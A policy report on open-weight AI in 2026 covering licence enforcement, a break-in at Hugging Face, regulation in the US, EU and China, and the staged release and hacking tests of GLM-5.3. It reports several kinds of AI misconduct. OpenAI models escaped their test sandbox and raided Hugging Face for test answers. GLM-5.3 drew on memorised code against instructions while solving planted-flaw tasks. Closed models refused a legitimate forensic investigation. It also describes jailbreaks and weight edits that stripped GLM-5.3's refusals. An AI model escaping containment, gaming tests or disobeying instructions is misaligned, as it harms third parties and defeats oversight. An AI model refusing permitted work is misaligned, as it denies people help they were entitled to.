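Even when the terms are visible, a court might not enforce them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably don't own copyright in their models' weights. Copyright protects human expression, and a computer produces the weights by running a training procedure. A copyright licence permits uses that would otherwise infringe copyright, so if there is no copyright, people don't need the licence and can ignore its conditions.

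A developer could instead claim that a user broke a contract. But some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who made it. Ben, who downloaded Ana's version of the OpenRAIL-M model, never dealt with BigScience. If Ana left out the restrictions, it is unclear what he agreed to.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts. They thought developers had had good opportunities to sue. Many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence appears to forbid, and large AI companies can afford lawyers. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but that public case did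 not depend on the developers' licences.

Klyman agrees that enforcement is difficult but expects most private companies to comply because of the legal risk. He adds that most users don't want to generate forbidden content. Even a company that doubts a court would uphold the restrictions may choose another model that works about as well rather than risk a lawsuit.

The South Korean company SK Telecom, for example, treats the restrictions as binding in its *BigScience RAIL Guide*. It sends doubtful cases, such as software that recommends job applicants to a human recruiter, to its open-source office for review. The guide also says that anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM must apply the same restrictions to the result. This shows a large company taking the licence seriously without a court ruling, although it doesn't prove that every employee follows the guide. The same rules would do little to stop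 an anonymous uploader.

Fear of breaking the rules can also discourage useful work. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, which found that none of them gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Testing whether a model will write malware may require breaking a rule against generating malware. With open weights, the developer can't block a researcher's account, but a cautious university might still tell her not to publish the results. A developer that wants outsiders to find flaws could avoid this by writing an exception for good-faith testing into its licence.

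Chae and colleagues would rely less on lawsuits. They suggest making people acknowledge the restrictions before downloading a model, which would also strengthen the argument that downloaders had agreed to them. They would let users report obvious violations and have platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. A platform can remove a model under its own rules even if the developer's copyright claim is weak.

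Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. They acknowledge that developers would have fewer ways to stop harmful uses if courts rejected their terms, but they don't think private companies should gain something like copyright over material the law leaves free, especially when some also use their terms to keep out competitors. A law against making sexual images of people without their consent would apply to Ben whether or not Ana had copied the licence.

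## The Hugging Face breach and the 2026 dispute over open weights

If a licence can't control how people use a published model, a government could restrict the model itself. By July 2026 American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A break-in at Hugging Face that month gave opponents of the limits a useful example, because the company had investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model after closed American models refused much of the work.

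### The logs that closed models refused

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models had escaped the isolated system meant to hold them and were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the company's first account of the breach, five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted language models to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The requests included real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards, which could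 not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Forlini later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company.

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

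The disclosure names Z.AI's own copy of GLM-5.2, so the team apparently did not need an uncensored derivative. But the team had unusually good equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. A small company would have to compress the model heavily, rent machines or use a weaker one.

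### What people made of the breach

On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Its founding partners included Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the breach as proof that defenders need advanced open models and urges regulators to treat such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

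Nvidia, however, went further than Hugging Face's disclosure and credited GLM-5.2 with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credited the model with quick forensic analysis, which is valuable but a smaller achievement than stopping an attack. It also said that AI tools had helped detect the attack. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* dates the analysis to after the security team had contained the attack.

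OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, thinks the provider's real problem was that it couldn't check who was asking. If Hugging Face had been able to prove that the logs came from its own servers, the provider could have made an exception for that one investigation. OpenMined builds tools for this kind of proof, so it has a stake in the idea, but its point is good. The breach shows that defenders need access to capable models, and publishing weights is only one way to provide it.

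Others focused more on where the attack came from. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under American computer crime law. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) traces the industry's campaign to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July, came close to the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley. The breach was not the main reason for the campaign. On 24 July, companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. It had 25 signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 by 27 July (PPC Land) and 235 by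 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The signatories concede that nobody can control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that open models still make people safer overall, because many teams can look for flaws and defenders can match the attackers' tools. They warn that if a few closed models run everything, one failure or break-in could affect everyone. They also say open models let customers keep control of their data and switch suppliers.

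Many signatories would benefit commercially. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many of the companies would like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI also signed.

Anthropic did not, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought it pointless to forbid American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to attempt a biological or computer attack.

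Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were also lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. The lobbying doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because measures against Chinese developers can fall well short of a ban on open weights. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these restrictions, because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones.

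The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the testing proposal as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). He expected models to wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. Amodei would address part of this objection by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without China's cooperation, mandatory American tests would delay American releases and do little about a model like Kimi K3.

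### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories argue plausibly that restricting open models could take tools mainly from people who follow the law. Criminals ignore usage policies and can steal access, trick a closed model or use models that are already public, while a company's security team obeys the rules and gets refused. Defenders can also share their work, so a fix that one team finds can protect everyone who installs it.

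The difficulty is getting everyone to install the fix. Suppose an open model finds a flaw in a program that runs on 10,000 servers, and owners install the fix on 95 per cent of them within a month. An attacker with the same model still has 500 servers to choose from. Amodei's main worry is biology, where a defence can't be copied like software. If a model helped someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. He considers broad access at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

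The answer could differ between fields and change over time. Open models might help attackers in the first weeks after release and defenders later, once companies have used them to find and fix old flaws.

The breach leaves most of the dispute unresolved. It shows that a closed developer can lose control of its models and that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate investigation. But GLM-5.2 helped investigators after closed models carried out the attack, so the case doesn't show how many attackers use open models. A model that will analyze exploit code for an investigator will probably also do so for a criminal.

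Better evidence is possible, at least for computer security:

- Incident reports could record which models each side used and whether another model would have done the same job. Hugging Face initially didn't know what kind of model had attacked it.
- Researchers could compare how quickly attacks appear after a capable model's release with how quickly most owners install fixes. If attacks speed up more than repairs after open releases, but not after closed ones of similar ability, that would count against the signatories.
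- Security teams could run trials in which attackers and defenders work with and without an open model. One group of defenders should have verified access to a closed model, because if they did equally well, Hugging Face's experience would be a weaker reason to publish weights.

Biological attacks are harder to study this way because nobody can ethically run a realistic one. Researchers would have to combine tests on harmless stand-ins with estimates of how long a countermeasure takes.

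The claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop also has a mixed record. The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab notes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers needed open weights to discover how shallow refusal training is. One study found that a single direction in a model's internal signals largely controls its refusals. Developers learned from this not to rely on refusals, but the finding also helped other people build the tools that now produce uncensored models. Giving selected researchers private access to the weights might preserve much of the scientific benefit, but the developer would then choose its own examiners, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

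### Who has duties once a model is copied

In the EU, legal duties for a general-purpose model depend largely on who counts as its "provider". OpenMined explains that the AI Act covers providers of both open and closed models, but exempts some providers of open models from some requirements. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and information about its design and use, and not charge for the model. An exempt developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if it is based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

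These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its advanced capabilities could seriously affect the EU as a whole. Regulators presume this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is equally capable.

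Someone who changes a model's abilities or risks enough also becomes a provider. Fine-tuning a model to draft contracts in Estonian probably wouldn't qualify, while training it to attack power grids probably would. Removing its refusals is a harder case, because this adds no knowledge to the model but gives users access to all the knowledge it already has. If the person who removed them is anonymous, the Commission has to find that person before it can enforce any duties.

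Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine providers, including foreign ones. It can make the provider of a hosted model change or withdraw the service, but such an order does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. A company that runs Qwen as a public chatbot in Shanghai therefore has duties that a company running the same model in Lyon does not. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, also makes recommendations to open-source communities.

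In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controlling exports of some AI technology. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the draft would cover certain models above technical thresholds that include 10^26 operations in training, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters already have to register transfers, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for a draft. Registration covers licensing Chinese technology abroad, and a developer that puts weights online under an open licence is offering them to people in every country, but it isn't clear when publishing a model counts as an export.

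### American policy up to November 2026

The federal government has mostly controlled closed models and chips. A rule issued under President Biden in January 2025 restricted exports of certain closed weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported, but did not restrict open weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

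In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing for new models, according to a clause quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the department did this in an unpublished letter, and that access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

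On 4 August White House officials told AI companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption included Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), officials might later include open models whose abilities improve sharply. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The exemption is a little surprising because a government institute had tested Kimi K3 only weeks earlier.

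Officials have also considered ways to discourage Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists sanctions, security warnings, procurement rules and liability for American companies that host them. A November report by Republicans on the House homeland security committee and by the committee on China warned of growing dependence on these models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific security risks but agrees with its proposal to support American alternatives.

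That report also shows that some companies take precautions that no open-weight rule requires. DoorDash, a delivery company, told the committees that it treats the output of such models as untrusted, checks the files' hashes and accepts only safe file formats. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that new federal rules in November restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. These rules may slow the training of future Chinese models.

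### How an exemption can change what developers publish

A developer that can avoid a test or some paperwork by publishing its weights has an extra reason to publish them.

| Rules | Option with fewer obligations | Where the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Free, open-source release | Models with systemic risk |
| American voluntary testing, as reported | Open weights | Possibly after a sharp rise in ability |
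| China's draft export controls | Access through a website, app or programming interface | Models outside the controlled categories |

The American exemption is the hardest to justify on safety grounds. The Commerce Department could suspend Fable 5 after its release, but it could not have suspended downloaded weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model. *Beyond the Binary* had warned of a similar two-tier system in the EU, with rigorous scrutiny for closed models and little for equally capable open ones. The EU limits the problem by excluding models that pose systemic risk from its exemption.

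OpenMined cites reports that government pressure on closed models is already pushing some developers towards open weights, because officials can't make a provider switch them off. It is uncertain how strong this effect is. A company that released its best model openly would skip a voluntary 30-day review, which is a modest benefit, but would give up the income from selling exclusive access. The exemption is more likely to matter to an undecided developer, or to foreign customers who suddenly lost access to Fable.

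An exemption can also influence the terms of a release. The EU's exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. A developer unsure whether a list of forbidden uses meets that condition may leave the list out. A developer whose planned model would slightly exceed 10^25 operations might train it a little less to stay below that threshold. China's draft would instead discourage open release, since its commerce ministry says online access to certain AI services would stay outside the controls. A Chinese developer with a top-ten model might then sell access to it and publish only a weaker version.

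Exempting open models still makes sense for many small developers and universities, whose models pose little danger and who can't afford lawyers. Limiting the exemption according to a model's capabilities would protect them without exempting the most capable models.

### Publishing in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that government safety institutes help set the thresholds for tiered release. Most models could stay freely downloadable. Verified researchers could apply to download some of the more dangerous ones, much as they do for medical records from UK Biobank. Others could experiment on a protected server without receiving the weights.

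In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel explain why they don't want to leave this to each company. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, but within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

Thinking Machines proposes a staged release process that a company could adopt on its own. The company would first offer a hosted model to a limited group, then open it to the public with monitoring, and perhaps eventually publish the weights. Before that last step, it could let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can still watch for abuse and cut people off. Security teams would get early access to repair their systems, and vetted researchers could study the weights. At each step the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which might mean never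 making the weights public.

Keeping the weights on a server avoids the weakness of Meta's access restrictions on LLaMA, which a single leak defeated. It also suits Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers would have to trust the company with their data and accept that it could withdraw the model, two of the problems that lead people to choose open weights.

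The company had recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before release, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and, as a further test, fine-tuned both models to stop refusing harmful requests. It credits OpenAI with the framework for the fine-tuning test, which suggests the gpt-oss work influenced at least one other developer. But it describes training the models only to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking.

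Thinking Machines concluded that the Inkling models added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Developers usually make this marginal comparison, and its baseline rises as open models become more capable. The company says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI left the same question unanswered when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed framework that will include conditions for stopping.

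## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay for safety testing

Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It launched the model through its own services on 14 August 2026 but kept the weights private for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. It published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August.

### From launch to published weights

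Z.AI published GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing institute, finished assessing the model on 8 July and found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All its gains came from post-training, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and earns rewards for good results. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that as this training grew, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

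The card calls the new capability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws. The company had not planned such a large improvement in exploiting them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's coding products and API from launch, so the delay applied only to the weights. Selected security partners also got access in controlled environments. Z.AI promised to release the weights two weeks after launch, once it had finished its safety tests and strengthened the model's protections. It set this date before it had all the test results, though it could still have postponed the release.

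### What the hacking scores measure

The scores in Z.AI's model card come from the company's own tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser bug into an attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Exploit flaws in 869 tasks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 216 tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

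CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real bugs in 188 software projects. The model has to write an input that makes the program fail in a way that a checking tool can detect, but it doesn't have to discover a new flaw. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology firm noze, points out that scores depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about the bug. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, an older OpenAI model solved 3.45 per cent of tasks with the least information and 17.12 per cent with the most. Z.AI doesn't specify in its notes on its settings how much information it gave the model.

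GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on this test is also too small to mean much. It amounts to about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and luck alone could easily move the score from a single run by a percentage point.

ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It divides an attack into 16 abilities in five tiers, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent is the average share of these abilities that it achieved, not the share of attacks it completed. Models sometimes demonstrate an ability through a different bug from the one the task intended, so the score is a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though it would matter little to an attacker which bug worked.

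All three tests show improvement, but the largest gains came in exploitation, where GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin.

### Reporting 2,436 flaws

Z.AI also announced that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company counted them after experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Axios and noze describe 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge calls the same 1,097 medium to high.

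This total doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can do alone. Z.AI's public register credits the findings to several Chinese security teams, and one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56 per cent of them. Axios attributes the discoveries to Z.AI's GLM models in general. The total also doesn't count the false leads people had to check. In a separate search described in the CyberGym paper, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed new flaws.

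Z.AI reported the flaws privately to the projects' maintainers and kept the details under embargo, as is usual for security holes. When noze read the register on 18 August, 53 findings were listed as disclosed and 2,383 as still under embargo. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects' code with a GLM model if their maintainers asked.

The weights were then due for release in ten days. Projects had an average of nine flaws each, and a common deadline for fixing a privately reported flaw is 90 days, so many maintainers would have struggled to finish in time. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, because an embargo can continue while users install the fixes. But Z.AI was about to give everyone a model much like the ones that had found these flaws, and keeping the reports secret would not stop someone from using it to find the same flaws again.

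### What still applied after 28 August

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German news site for IT professionals, describes the licence that came with the weights. Like the permissive MIT licence, it lets people use, modify and sell the model, but it adds one unusual condition. A company that sells access to models as a service must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over 12 consecutive months. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

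| Measure | What it does once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Early access for security partners | Nothing, since anyone can download the model |
| Controls on Z.AI's own services | Affect only people who use those services |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Works until someone tricks the model or edits its weights |
| Security review in the licence | Applies to hosting companies above the revenue threshold |
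| Embargo on unfixed flaws | Keeps the existing reports secret, but others can find the flaws themselves |

The licence condition is the measure most likely to be followed, because companies of that size have lawyers who read licences. Those companies are unlikely to attack anyone themselves, but the review could still help because many people who can't run such a large model will rent it from a hosting company, and a careless host could serve thousands of attackers. But an attacker can choose a smaller host, which needs no review.

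Z.AI also has a commercial reason for the condition. It sells access to GLM-5.3, and the largest cloud companies could offer the same model to far more customers. Because Z.AI controls the scope of the review, it can delay those competitors, even if that is not its intent.

Axios reported that Z.AI itself acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after release.

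### Copies and compressed versions

By 6 September, nine days after publication, Z.AI's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads. The same person or program can download a model repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. The page also linked to three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, began publishing compressed versions on the day the weights came out. The uncompressed model takes up 1,508 gigabytes. KIberblick lists compressed sizes from 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality, to 467 gigabytes for a more accurate version. A desktop computer costing about €10,000 could barely load the 467-gigabyte version.

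KIberblick argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone who could afford the hardware to run the model could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial one. This underrates the value of a private copy, which KIberblick acknowledges no provider can monitor or switch off. The hardware is also less of a barrier than the file sizes suggest. According to noze, one program can run GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.3, with only about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest of the model from disk as needed. This is slow, but an attacker searching public code for flaws can leave a computer running overnight.

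People also removed the model's refusals, and the uncensored GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in October was one result.

### What outside testers found

At launch, outsiders had little evidence about GLM-5.3 itself. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch announcement and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated. It cited the British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, in which K3 never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

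Tests of GLM-5.3 soon made the comparison with K3 less reassuring. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the institute estimated the model was about four months behind leading American models.

Twelve days later Anthropic published its own results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in the spring. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On a harder internal test,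 GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic's staff also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued for mandatory safety tests, so its results deserve some caution. But CAISI's estimate fits them well. Both suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the leading closed models of the spring, while Z.AI's own table shows it well behind those of the summer.

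Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They also edited the weights to weaken the refusals, and the altered model could still do most ordinary tasks.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested the published version on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of them, so Irregular apparently didn't need to bypass any safeguards. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment.

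These tests all came after Z.AI had strengthened the model. They show that its protections were weak, but without similar tests of the 14 August version, they can't show whether the two-week delay had improved those protections. Z.AI's model card gives detailed settings for its coding and hacking tests but no safety test results. KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

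Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and examined how it reached its answers. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite being told not to.

This could mean that some tests overstate the model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Z.AI had restricted internet access during CyberGym to prevent cheating, but that doesn't stop the model from recalling code it saw in training. Recall can't explain all of the model's results, though, since Anthropic's staff used it to find previously unreported flaws. An attacker may also benefit from a model that remembers popular open-source programs, because many of the servers worth attacking run them.

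### How much time two weeks gives defenders

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long defenders have before open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

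AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The second kind of test simulated a whole attack on a company. One attack required 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at hacking even when it came out, so its lag on this test was probably longer than AISI's headline range.

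The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, which made the attacks easier than real ones, but AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large gains in April. By late September, Anthropic's results suggested that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview in at least one kind of exploit work.

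AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. During the months when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A two-week delay adds little to this head start, lengthening a four-month one by about 12 per cent and a seven-month one by about 7 per cent.

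The extra time could still help people who had no access to restricted closed models. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could ask Z.AI for a scan, or pay to use GLM-5.3 through its API, before attackers had private copies. Security partners could learn what kinds of attack the model tended to produce. Z.AI could watch for misuse by its customers and adjust the model before publishing it, though it would catch only people careless enough to attempt crimes through its servers.

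Two weeks is long enough to find and report flaws, but often too short to fix them and get the fixes installed. Publishing a fix also gives attackers information about the flaw. In another test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, was given public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. It combined them into a working exploit with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.AI's prices, this cost $20.40. Once maintainers publish a fix, anyone who hasn't installed it by the next morning may therefore be in more danger than before.

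A longer delay would help more, but it would also hurt Z.AI more, since customers choose open-weight models partly to run them on their own machines. Waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws Z.AI had reported to them would serve the delay's purpose better than setting a fixed release date. But slow maintainers could then hold up the release, so the delay would also need a final deadline.

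### The framework Z.AI helped write

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their joint framework for deciding how to release open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach the frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together when deciding whether a release is too risky:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
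- **Threat source:** who might cause harm, from ordinary users who copy published tricks to organisations with the resources of a model developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example through good computer security.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for deciding this, which they call a holistic judgement.

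One consequence is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't choose who uses it. Even the least skilled users matter, since an expert can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. Another consequence is that a model that is too dangerous this year could become acceptable next year if defences improve.

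The resilience test is hard to apply to published weights. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone can download the weights, so they reach every society at once. A bank in Singapore may install a fix within hours, while a rural hospital elsewhere may run old software for years. A developer that judged resilience by the best-defended countries would leave the others exposed.

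The framework then sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take precautions | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

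Tse and colleagues don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, but they cite it as an example of a staged release, which is the treatment for the yellow zone. Precautions that depend on limited access end when the weights become public. Full publication makes most sense, then, if the developer has learned enough to move the model to the green zone, where even an uncensored version must pose an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues don't explain what Z.AI learned in two weeks that would justify this move for GLM-5.3.

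Tse and colleagues also want hosting platforms to share responsibility for the precautions that make a yellow release tolerable. They consider platforms the natural place to check users' identities and monitor use, and they suggest monitoring derivatives and sharing early warnings about misuse.

A site like Hugging Face could carry out the identity checks if other sites also required them for copies. Monitoring suits companies that run models for customers. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues leave the response to developers, hosts and users together.

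Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.AI, which has an interest in how readers see this example. The framework's only source for the GLM-5.3 release is Z.AI's own post on X from 14 August, when the tests were still under way. The post can show what Z.AI planned, but it can't confirm Tse and colleagues' statement that the company finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights.

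Their account of the order of events also differs slightly from launch reports. They write that security partners tested the model before access widened, but according to those reports, customers could use it from the day Z.AI announced it. Both could be true if the partners started testing before the announcement.

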